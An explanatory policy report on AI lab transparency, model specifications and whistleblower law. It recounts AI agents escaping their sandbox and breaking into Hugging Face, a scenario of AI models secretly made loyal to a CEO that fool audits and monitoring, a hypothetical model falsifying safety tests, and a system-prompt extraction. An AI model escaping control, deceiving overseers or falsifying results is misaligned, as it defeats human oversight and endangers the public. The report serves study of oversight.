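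They also expect openness to weaken the incentive to race. Many researchers agree that it would be a shame to lose models that think in readable English, but each company has a reason to work on alternatives in case a competitor develops one first. If everyone could see everyone else's research, a company could stop worrying about a competitor's secret breakthrough and would gain little from making its own. One reader objected that this overlooks the advantage of being first, since a company could still profit before others copied its method.

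The drawback of total transparency is that most algorithms would leak, including to any secret project that broke the US–China agreement. The authors compared it with two less open arrangements and guessed how much algorithmic progress would leak under each.

| Arrangement | Who sees the research | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | About 67% |
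| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside a secure area, who send out redacted reports | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who live on site and can't send information out | About 14% |

They call these figures very rough and say that they aren't security experts. If the figures are about right, filtered transparency gives up most of the public scrutiny, and nearly half of the algorithms still leak. Keeping researchers confined on site would protect far more, but they consider this incredibly difficult. They would rather limit the damage from leaks by slowing the discovery of new algorithms. Total transparency is therefore part of a deal to slow down, and the case for it is much weaker if companies are still racing.

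Disclosure would also be hard to reverse. The reader who raised the advantage of being first also warned that newly published techniques might make existing models dangerously capable if their weights are already available for download, and nobody can recall those weights. The AI 2027 authors worry that companies would avoid safety tests that might embarrass them, because they couldn't hide the results.

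### Why public release is the wrong trigger

Many disclosure rules take effect when a company releases a model. For example, a transparency framework that Anthropic proposed in 2025 would have companies publish a document about each new model "at the time of deployment". This timing makes sense if the danger comes from customers, who can't misuse a model before they have it.

Testing a model just before public release is too late if the model is already dangerous inside the company. In early 2025, the research nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that AI agents in internal use could sabotage research, copy their weights to outside computers or recruit human supporters. Some of this could happen during training, before there is a finished model to test. METR compares AI with dangerous pathogens and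 nuclear technology, for which governments require strong security long before anyone uses the product.

The delay between internal use and release matters more when AI automates research. Suppose a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, with an AI research multiplier of 10 throughout. In those six months, its algorithms would advance as much as in five years of human research. By the time a rule requiring disclosure at release applied, the company would probably be using a much stronger model internally, and the public disclosure would describe the older one.

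Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the rules should cover large AI developers, not particular models or uses. A company would then have the same duties whether or not it planned to sell a given model.

### What OpenAI let METR see

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said most of the activity came from an internal research prototype it never meant to release, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered that prototype.

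Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face on the 20th and the public on the 21st.

OpenAI then invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure, or OpenAI's handling of the affair. METR was free to describe these terms, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states that, except where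 its report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this might leave things out, OpenAI gave them a broader set of 1,196. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. Being on site clearly helped because they could ask for what was missing, which readers of a published report can't do.

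Kokotajlo told the Senate subcommittee in September that there had been several groups of rogue agents, but that METR got to investigate only one incident, in six days. He compared this to investigating a worker's death at Jurassic Park without being able to ask about the other dinosaurs that had escaped.

The two published accounts mostly support Kokotajlo, though he left out that OpenAI had tripled the planned time and kept supplying data. OpenAI describes unauthorised communication between agents in May, a security breach inside the company in late June and early July, and the later attack on its own infrastructure. Only the security breach fell within the dates METR covered, and nearly all the transcripts METR read were from 7 July or later. The public therefore knows about the other two incidents mainly from OpenAI.

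The most important thing METR couldn't investigate may be OpenAI's own decisions. According to OpenAI's report, staff received an alert on 27 June, traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The break-in at Hugging Face followed two weeks later. An outside investigator would want to know why staff gave that advice.

METR was much more positive, and called the exercise an "excellent precedent". It stands by its findings, but admits that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some choices in drafting the report. The Decoder reported that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in more depth. One commenter on METR's report went further and suggested that the law require investigations of incidents above a certain severity, with the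 kind of access and independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

### Questionnaires, auditors and paperwork

Cotra had seen the limits of voluntary disclosure before. She worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which used a questionnaire to ask OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta about the risk of losing control of their models. She writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that METR had to justify every question in advance by its connection to misalignment. It could ask whether a model thought in something other than English, but not for a detailed description of its training. Because of this requirement, METR couldn't discover problems it hadn't already thought of.

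Lawyers and communications staff then reviewed the answers. For months, while the companies decided what to redact, only a tiny group at METR could discuss the full information. When more experts saw the material, they quickly raised new considerations. A friend of Cotra's compared the process to a security audit in which the auditor can't see the building's blueprints and has to ask whether the owner knows of any unlocked doors.

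A company could publish a safety case, keep it up to date and answer every question truthfully, and still reveal very little. This is a serious problem for the milder proposals, and Cotra therefore finds total research transparency very attractive. With it, experts wouldn't have to guess in advance which facts will matter, and they could check directly whether a company was following a rule.

Cotra doesn't expect full transparency, however, because governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up enormously valuable trade secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She thinks a more limited system based on outside auditors is most likely. She describes METR's job as building the prototype, and she is especially keen on placing auditors inside companies. She thinks this could achieve a lot, but warns that anything short of full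 transparency will make it harder to know whether an AI deserves trust.

Auditors can see confidential material without publishing it, which removes much of the conflict between disclosure and trade secrets. But the public then has to trust a small group who depend on the company's cooperation. In METR's first exercise of this kind, one employee spent three weeks inside a company and had to avoid revealing confidential information in meetings with his own manager. A legal right of access would make auditors more independent, but there would still be few of them.

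More access also gives reviewers more to read. At OpenAI, METR had over a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long, and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that they had lied. Total research transparency would produce far more material. It would also bring in many more readers, including rival companies with good reason to look for faults, but these readers would probably have to rely on AI too.

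### China, trade secrets and security

Kokotajlo admits that disclosure would help some bad actors learn some things sooner. He thinks company leaders and officials exaggerate this harm, because Chinese intelligence will probably already know most of what is disclosed, and reading a safety case doesn't help anyone build a better model. Fist and colleagues make a similar argument about industry-wide technical trends, which most leading companies in the US and China probably understand already. They would still withhold details of new breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about.

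This reply works well for the 2024 and 2025 proposals, which reveal what a model can do and why its developers consider it safe, but less well for Plan A, which would publish the methods themselves. Spies may steal a lot, but they rarely get everything, and what they get might be late. Plan A doesn't really deny this. It responds that China would be bound by the same agreement and would have to open its own research too.

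The milder proposals also protect trade secrets, either by letting companies redact them or by not requiring them to disclose how they achieved a result. In Plan A, the loss of trade secrets is partly intentional, because a company that can't keep an algorithm to itself has less reason to rush to find it. The authors expect opposition from the leading companies, which have the most to lose, and from much of the US executive branch.

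Disclosure is harder to reconcile with security. Good security normally means that few people know anything sensitive, and the authors want strong security too, because a stolen model could end up with terrorists or in a secret military project. Kokotajlo proposes protecting the weights while sharing knowledge about the model. This removes much of the conflict, but his 10,000 outside researchers would need accounts, and each account is another possible way in. Employees who can discuss a safety case freely might also reveal something useful to a thief. Still, OpenBrain's removal of likely whistleblowers illustrates the danger of too much secrecy.

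### What the law requires

American states have started to require some disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the three with laws on the most advanced AI: California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the Illinois law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

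The California and New York laws are fairly similar. Both place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a threshold New York copied from California (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*). These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal models. Developers must publish a report on each new model when they release it and tell the state about serious incidents. California also requires large developers to send it regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation, while New York can fine developers up to $3 million for repeat violations.

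Much of this information goes only to officials. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours but exempt them from its public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) suggests that states share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulation, which would give officials more information but not the public.

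The threshold for a reportable incident is also high. In New York, loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Fist and colleagues conclude that neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident.

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send their safety framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. They publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce risks. The report is due before the model goes on the European market, so a company may never have to report on a model that it keeps for its own research.

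Fist and colleagues list five kinds of information that would help outsiders follow automated AI research: general trends in AI capabilities, how well AI does research tasks, how far each company has automated its research, how it manages the risks, and its model specification. They recommend a legal duty to disclose only the last two, along with protection for whistleblowers. Companies would share the rest voluntarily, including the difference between their internal and public models and how they divide their compute.

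This keeps the burden low if the risks turn out to be small, but it relies on companies to volunteer the most time-sensitive information. A company gaining a lead through automated research would have the least reason to do so. One bill they discuss, the AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026, comes closer to the TIME proposal. It would require a report if an internal model showed, unprompted, that it could substantially speed up or automate AI research. The US government collected some information of this kind under emergency powers in 2024, but never finalised a rule to make the reporting permanent.

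The table compares the authors' main requests with the duties in California's law and New York's incoming one.

| Information | What the AI 2027 authors want | What the two state laws require |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities of unreleased models | Public disclosure, starting when the company first observes them | No general duty to publish |
| Research speedup from AI | Regular estimates from companies | Nothing |
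| Safety of internal models | A public safety case that outsiders can examine | A general public framework, and confidential risk summaries in California |
| Incidents | Much more access for outside investigators | Reports to the state above a threshold of harm, with no independent investigation |
| Training methods and experiments | Almost immediate publication, under Plan A | Nothing |

A company may therefore still use a model for months without telling the public it exists, let it do most of the company's research, and keep the evidence about its safety private.

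## Why publish the rules that a model is trained to follow?

The AI 2027 authors want AI companies to publish their model specifications and system prompts, the texts they use to control how a model behaves. Whoever writes these texts could instruct a widely used model to serve its owner against the users' interests. The authors fear that a chief executive could take over a country by giving such instructions to a superhuman AI.

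### How the texts shape behaviour

A model specification lists the goals, rules and priorities that a company wants a model to follow. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain's specification for Agent-1 combines vague goals like "assist the user" with a long list of specific dos and don'ts. *Make The Prompt Public*, also from the AI Futures Project, describes how researchers and AIs convert a specification into thousands of questions, then train the model on good and bad answers to each, often for weeks or months.

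A system prompt, the block of text that the company puts before every conversation, is much quicker to change because a new line takes effect without retraining. Users usually can't see the prompt, which might give the model's name, the tools it can use and the topics it should avoid. In 2024, a line in the prompt for Google's image generator asked for a mix of ethnicities and ended with "Do not mention or reveal these guidelines." As a result of the request for a mix, the generator put black and brown people into pictures of Vikings and Nazi soldiers.

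A specification also has to settle what happens when its rules conflict. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, counts more than 800 pairs of principles in OpenAI's specification that could conflict. An owner who wanted a model's loyalty might therefore need only a clause that settled such conflicts in his favour, rather than an openly sinister rule.

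### Grok's hidden instructions

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, started answering unrelated questions with rants about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI apologised and blamed a rogue employee. According to Grok, someone had added an instruction to its prompt telling it to accept this narrative as real and to reflect it even in answers about other things. The AI Futures Project warns that Grok may have made this up, and notes that some people suspected a separate tool, rather than the prompt, had caused the rants.

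xAI then published Grok's system prompt. Most of the opening was mundane, with instructions on searching the web, reading posts on X and remembering earlier conversations. The company has since kept its prompts in a public repository, where anyone can look for changes.

The AI Futures Project was more worried by an earlier incident, in which someone at xAI told Grok to avoid mentioning Musk's role in spreading misinformation. Users are much less likely to notice a missing name than a rant about South Africa in reply to an unrelated question.

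A published prompt is useful only if it matches the one in use. Publishing Grok's prompt didn't prevent another unauthorised change in July 2025, after which Grok made frequent antisemitic comments. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan points out that xAI's risk management framework of 20 August still described no measures against such changes.

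### From a biased chatbot to a secret loyalty

*Make The Prompt Public* starts with fairly ordinary abuses. If people increasingly get their information from AI, a company could steer them towards its owner's opinions in ways that seem natural. It could also sell influence to advertisers, so that a sad user who asks for reassurance gets a recommendation for a particular brand of antidepressant. The authors don't expect OpenAI to do anything that blatant, but they would like to be able to check.

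Their larger concern is who will control superintelligence. Many of the team's tabletop exercises end in a struggle between the government and the AI companies, and the outcome sometimes depends on the wording of the specification. An AI that must always obey the chief executive, even against its usual ethical rules, could help him bring down a government. An AI that follows the company's orders only when they are legal and come through normal procedures should refuse.

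*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) describes a harder case, in which the published rules look fine and the loyalty is secret. Alex Kastner developed the scenario with the AI Futures Project while in a training programme for AI safety researchers. It uses the companies, models and dates of AI 2027, but assumes that developers can give AIs the goals they intend.

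In July 2027, OpenBrain's chief executive fears that the government will push him aside. He has private access to a version of Agent-3 that never refuses requests and keeps no logs, and he asks it whether he could make the company's AIs secretly loyal to him. It replies that he probably could if someone switched off some of the monitoring. He gets the access he needs from a few submissive employees by pretending to investigate spies.

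In August, the chief executive's copies of Agent-3 retrain OpenBrain's models on corrupted data. Agent-4 then appears to follow the specification, but its real goal is to advance his interests. The government sets up an Oversight Committee and takes away his special access, but Agent-4 is already loyal to him and passes that loyalty on to Agent-5, which is clever enough to fool the rival companies' audits. Agent-5 runs social media algorithms and advises politicians, and the chief executive ends up secretly controlling the President.

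The team's guesses for the probability that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%, assuming that AIs don't take over themselves. Kastner admits that his assumptions are in tension. The chief executive has to be able to give an AI the goals he wants, while nobody else can find out what its goals are. But then he couldn't check its goals either, so he might be handing power to an AI that is only pretending to be loyal.

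One reader of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted that subtle manipulation would achieve so much. The reader guessed, with low confidence, that the chief executive's odds of becoming dictator are tiny to begin with, and that an AI less politically skilled than Agent-5 would raise them at most tenfold. This objection to the later part of the story is reasonable, but a secret loyalty could do a lot of damage without making anyone a dictator.

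### The full safeguard

The AI Futures Project's June 2025 list included three measures against a coup. Companies would publish the specification and system prompt, testers would search both texts for anything that could help someone seize power, and all queries from a chief executive or the US president would be logged and monitored.

Kastner suggests closing some of the gaps that the chief executive in his scenario exploits. All sufficiently powerful AIs, including those inside the company, would have to follow the specification, so that nobody has a private model that never refuses. Monitoring would cover every employee and be tamper-proof by the time AIs can hide their goals and shape their successors. Ideally, no single person or AI would understand the whole monitoring system.

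Suppose a chief executive wants his company's popular chatbot to turn users against a bill that would regulate the company. The table shows how each measure might expose him, and how he might get around it.

| Measure | What outsiders know without it | What they could detect with it | How he might avoid detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public system prompt | Some answers about the bill seem slanted | An added line telling the model to criticise the bill | Train the bias into the model |
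| Public specification | Nobody can tell whether the slant is intended | A rule favouring the company, or answers that break a published rule on neutrality | Leave the rule out of the public version |
| Outside testing | A vague clause about "protecting the company" attracts little attention | The clause overrides neutrality when the two conflict | Build a model that recognises tests |
| Logged queries | His private request to an AI leaves no trace | An independent monitor could find the request | Use an unlogged model, or ask a person |

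Publishing the prompt and logging queries work much better together. If the prompt is public, someone who wants to bias the model has to do it through training, which takes longer and normally involves more people. If his own queries are logged, he can't safely replace those people with AIs.

Logging is also the measure with the most obvious practical problems. A president's queries may contain military secrets, so the public can't read the logs, and a monitor whom the president can dismiss offers little protection. The June 2025 list doesn't specify who should monitor the logs. Kastner's story also shows why the chief executive shouldn't be able to switch logging off.

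### Does the model follow the published text?

AI 2027 itself raises the most basic objection, which is that a company can write a specification and try to train a model to follow it, but "can't check to see whether or not it worked". The company can only observe that the model seems to be following the specification so far. Tech Policy Press' *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* makes a similar point about regulation. Officials who judge a company by the wording of its prompts may certify what the company intends, while fine-tuning makes the model do something else.

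Chan therefore wants companies to report how well their models follow each part of the specification, before and after release, and to document serious violations. This would help, but the results may be hard to interpret. A test might miss failures that appear only in very long conversations, and it may be unclear whether a model that complies 98% of the time is meaningfully safer than one that complies 95%. Companies might also make their rules vaguer so they are easier to satisfy.

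Publishing the rules is still useful when training doesn't reliably make a model follow them, because people can hold the company to those rules. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after finding that the model flattered users, contrary to the behaviour OpenAI intended. Without a public specification, outsiders can complain about such behaviour, but they can't show that it breaks the company's own rules.

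A dishonest company could publish one specification and train on another. Kastner mentions that his hypothetical chief executive could also do this, by giving the public a summary that leaves out the model's ultimate deference to him. *Make The Prompt Public* relies on ordinary corporate law to deter such lies. Companies have reasons to lie about car emissions and calories too, but most are honest about most things because regulators, investors and journalists punish lies more harshly than silence. The authors also expect that someone on the alignment team would report a secret specification if the law protected them.

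That is a good answer to a plot that needs a team of engineers, but a weak one to Kastner's scenario, where AIs do the engineering and the employees who grant access don't know what the access is for. Chan also thinks a published specification is unlikely to reveal a secret loyalty. The case for logging and tamper-proof monitoring is strongest here.

The authors also consider a chief executive who waits until he controls superintelligence and then rewrites the specification. They hope that a well-aligned AI would refuse the new version, since its existing rules require it to behave ethically and obey the law. But this assumes that the training worked and that the earlier rules didn't already give him the final say.

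It may soon be easier to check that a company is using the prompt it published. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an August 2026 report on a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. The test ran inside a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that kept the model's weights and the test questions confidential. Hardware attestation, a signed proof of what code a machine is running, let the parties approve the code before loading anything secret. Chan suggests using attestation to prove that the live system prompt matches the public one, though this might reduce performance. Matching the prompts wouldn't reveal a loyalty hidden in the weights.

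### Does publication help attackers?

ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* reports industry warnings that criminals could exploit published prompts. They might, for example, use the wording of a safety rule to look for a way round it. But ITPro concludes that Anthropic's publication of its prompts didn't significantly increase the threat.

Unpublished prompts are hard to keep secret. The programmer Simon Willison got OpenAI's unpublished prompt for ChatGPT's study mode by asking the model to print it. He got the same text through several approaches, so he thinks it is real. Outsiders can therefore sometimes catch a hidden instruction without the company's help, but only in products they can use.

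Specifications could contain more dangerous material, such as a list of secret bomb-making techniques that the model must never mention. Publishing that list would be foolish, so the AI 2027 authors would let a company redact it if the company explained why and had independent experts confirm that the redacted part contained nothing else. Anthropic's tests for nuclear risks involve more secrecy, because the government's experts don't tell the company what they are testing for.

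### What companies publish

OpenAI publishes its Model Spec and Anthropic publishes Claude's Constitution. When Chan wrote his GovAI post, they were the only companies that had published specifications. Google DeepMind had released rules for an older chatbot, Sparrow, but it was unclear whether they applied to its current models. THE Journal reported that Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026 but had not yet used it in training.

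The companies that publish prompts are partly different from those that publish the rules their models are trained to follow. In March 2026, according to Chan, xAI published the prompts for Grok's chat assistant, its assistant on X and its service for software developers. Anthropic published those for its website and phone apps, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind published none. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) notes that Anthropic's published prompts left out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use.

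### Laws and bills

*Make The Prompt Public* recommends that governments consider making publication compulsory, and suggests that this would suit countries outside the AI race. If one large market required publication, everyone could read the published rules. The European Union is a large market, but its Code of Practice has signatories send their specifications and system prompts to the AI Office, not to the public. Chan argues that signatories must include the prompts for all their own products that use the model, since prompts can differ between products. For instance, Grok 4's chat prompt had a rule about non-partisan answers that was missing from the version for developers.

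US Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. To qualify, a developer would have to publish its specification before deployment and update it within 30 days of releasing a new version. The bill's definition of a specification includes system prompts and the instructions given to people who rate a model's answers. Developers could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing.

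VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) reported that the AI Futures Project had advised on the draft bill and tentatively endorsed it. Senator Cynthia Lummis's office said in a press release that the bill "requires AI developers to publicly disclose model specifications", but a developer could keep its specification secret by giving up the legal protection the bill offers. Kokotajlo objected to this loophole. He also thought that the bill's 30-day deadline could be too long in a crisis, and that companies might redact too much. Kastner's chief executive would have little to fear from the bill, because the model he uses never leaves the company.

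In August 2026, Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress (IFP) concluded that making companies publish their specifications would take new legislation. Ball (2025) had already drafted such a law, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. It would apply to developers of language models made for children, and to developers with at least 25 million monthly American users whose products minors might use. These developers would have to publish a specification, explain how it ranks conflicting instructions, and keep a public archive of every version with the reasons for each change. Under these thresholds, a company that used its models only for its own research would not have to publish anything.

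## What would protect employees who report dangers?

The AI 2027 authors' disclosure proposals depend partly on employees speaking up when their company hides something. If a company leaves a bad test result out of its safety case, the people who ran the test know, but outsiders who have never used the model have little chance of noticing.

Very few employees might be able to report dangers during an intelligence explosion, because Kokotajlo expects only a few teams, the company's leaders and its security staff to know what the newest models can do. In AI 2027, one of these insiders leaks the memo about Agent-4. In their TIME article, Kokotajlo and Ball judged that SB 1047's whistleblower protections had ended up "reasonably close to the ideal".

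### OpenAI's exit terms and the Right to Warn

In 2023, while working at OpenAI, Kokotajlo told its chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company should "pivot to safety", according to the NZ Herald. By Kokotajlo's account, Altman claimed to agree but little changed. Kokotajlo quit in April 2024.

OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign an agreement or lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement barred them from ever criticising OpenAI, even over facts that were already public, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains. Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking about $2 million, according to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo*. After the terms became public, OpenAI apologised and promised to remove them from future contracts.

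The law that allowed those terms hasn't changed much. American courts usually let adults sign away their rights unless the contract violates an important public policy. A court might refuse to enforce such an agreement against a whistleblower, but few people would want to risk their savings on that.

On 4 June 2024, Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar and ten other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their models but have only weak duties to tell governments, and none to tell the public. Without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, and confidentiality agreements keep them quiet. The letter called on companies to accept four principles:

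- The company doesn't forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
- Current and former employees can raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They can also raise concerns openly, including with the public, if they protect trade secrets.
- The company doesn't retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

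The signatories accepted that once a proper anonymous process exists, employees should use it before going public. Until then, they wanted to keep the freedom to speak publicly. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

### An engineer's case

A company can ignore voluntary principles, so legal protection matters too. American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, but much of what worries the signatories is legal.

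Suppose an engineer in San Francisco maintains the computers her company uses to test new models. She discovers that an internal model has been falsifying the results of the safety tests it runs on its successor. She tells her manager, who thanks her but keeps using the model. Nobody instructed the model to falsify results, and she knows of no law against relying on them. She wants to tell the government.

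The table compares the protections she might look to. The last column describes a bill, not a law in force.

| | General law in California | SB 53's special protections | EU rules | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and contractors |
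| Which dangers count | Violations of any law or regulation | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's safety rules | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and failure to respond properly to a serious danger |
| Who may receive the report | A government agency, or someone inside the company | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | The company or the authorities, and in some cases the public | Regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress, or a manager or colleague with power to act |
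| Main remedies | Compensation or the job back | A court order against retaliation, and legal fees | Compensation and interim relief under national law | The job back, double back pay with interest, and damages |

General US law probably wouldn't protect an employee who reports a danger. No federal statute covers private-sector whistleblowers in general, although special laws cover industries such as railways and food. California's main statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, is quite strong, but it applies only to reports of legal violations. Judges have also created some protection for people fired for reasons that offend public policy, but she couldn't easily predict whether it would cover her. According to LawAI, federal trade secret law gives immunity to someone who confides in an official or a lawyer only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She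 could therefore lose her job and be sued.

Her job may exclude her from SB 53's special protections. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI policy, limits them to employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, so someone who maintains computers might not qualify. If she did, she would need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and false test results alone don't show such a danger. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

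But SB 53 also gives her a less obvious route to protection. A "critical safety incident" includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers must report such incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. If her company knew of one and didn't report it in time, it broke the law, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports that violation, whatever their job.

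The company could argue that the falsified results didn't increase the risk enough. That argument might well succeed, since Fist and colleagues think SB 53 wouldn't have required OpenAI to disclose even the break-in at Hugging Face. California's Office of Emergency Services takes incident reports from the public, but it isn't on SB 53's own list of protected recipients. Reporting there could therefore leave her unprotected if the incident didn't qualify and she had no other violation to report.

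Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggests making it illegal for a company to lie about whether it follows its own safety framework, which would also create a violation that employees can report. SB 53 now bans materially false statements of this kind by large developers, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban would help the engineer if the company knowingly used the false results to tell the public that it had followed its framework, but not if the company said nothing.

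The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law, and the AI Act extends this to breaches of the Act. An engineer whose company knows its test results are false might be able to report such a breach, because the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which is hard to do with false results. The European Commission's AI Office also has a channel that Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) describe in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* as the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI. The Directive also protects some public disclosures, for example when there is an imminent danger to the public interest. But national courts in Europe enforce these protections, so they would be much more useful to an employee in Dublin than to one in San Francisco. If the company never put the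 model on the European market, there might be no breach to report.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the US Senate, would do the most to help employees who report dangers. It would cover them whatever their role, and they wouldn't need to identify a law that had been broken. They could report a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that federal employees have had a similar standard for decades, and that courts haven't read it as requiring a catastrophe.

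However, the words about failing to respond are new, and Gitau and colleagues want to delete them. Her company might rerun a couple of tests and then argue that it had responded. The bill protects her if she reasonably believes the response was inadequate, which should weaken this defence. But courts could take years to settle what an appropriate response is, and the first whistleblowers would have to act without knowing.

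### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the House version. According to LawAI, he was also behind an attempt to stop states from regulating AI, so protecting whistleblowers appeals to some opponents of heavier regulation. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported that 22 groups had urged the chairman of the committee handling the bill to support it.

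In June 2026, LegisLetter's tracking page for the bill, *S. 1792*, showed no action since its referral to that committee. The same month, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. When they wrote in August, neither S. 1792 nor the amendment had become law.

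Even if Congress passes these protections, they will not cover many outside testers. The bill protects people the company pays, but these testers work for independent organisations under unpaid agreements. A tester who saw that a company had reported only its favourable results could lose access for saying so. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

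The bill also doesn't mention equity, which OpenAI used as leverage in 2024. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court counted only the non-equity portion as back pay, doubling it would yield roughly $480,000 to $620,000 for each year out of work, about a normal year's full pay. The doubling would then make up for the missing equity but add little to deter the company. Gitau and colleagues think employees could probably recover vested equity under the bill, but whether they could recover unvested equity is unsettled.

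Many foreign employees are on visas that depend on their employer, so an employer that withdrew its sponsorship could force them to leave the country long before they won a case. Gitau and colleagues propose letting these employees stay and work while their complaints are pending.

Another weakness is that the bill mostly helps people who have already spoken. It stops employers from using contracts to take away a whistleblower's rights, but it doesn't punish them for writing intimidating contracts. A March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, the auditor that works for Congress, found that broad confidentiality agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. The US financial regulator has a rule that makes imposing such an agreement an offence in itself, and one case led to an $18 million penalty. Sayidali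 and colleagues want a similar rule for AI.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

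Two Anthropic research leads publicly agreed with him under their own names while still working there. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%, and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported both posts in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

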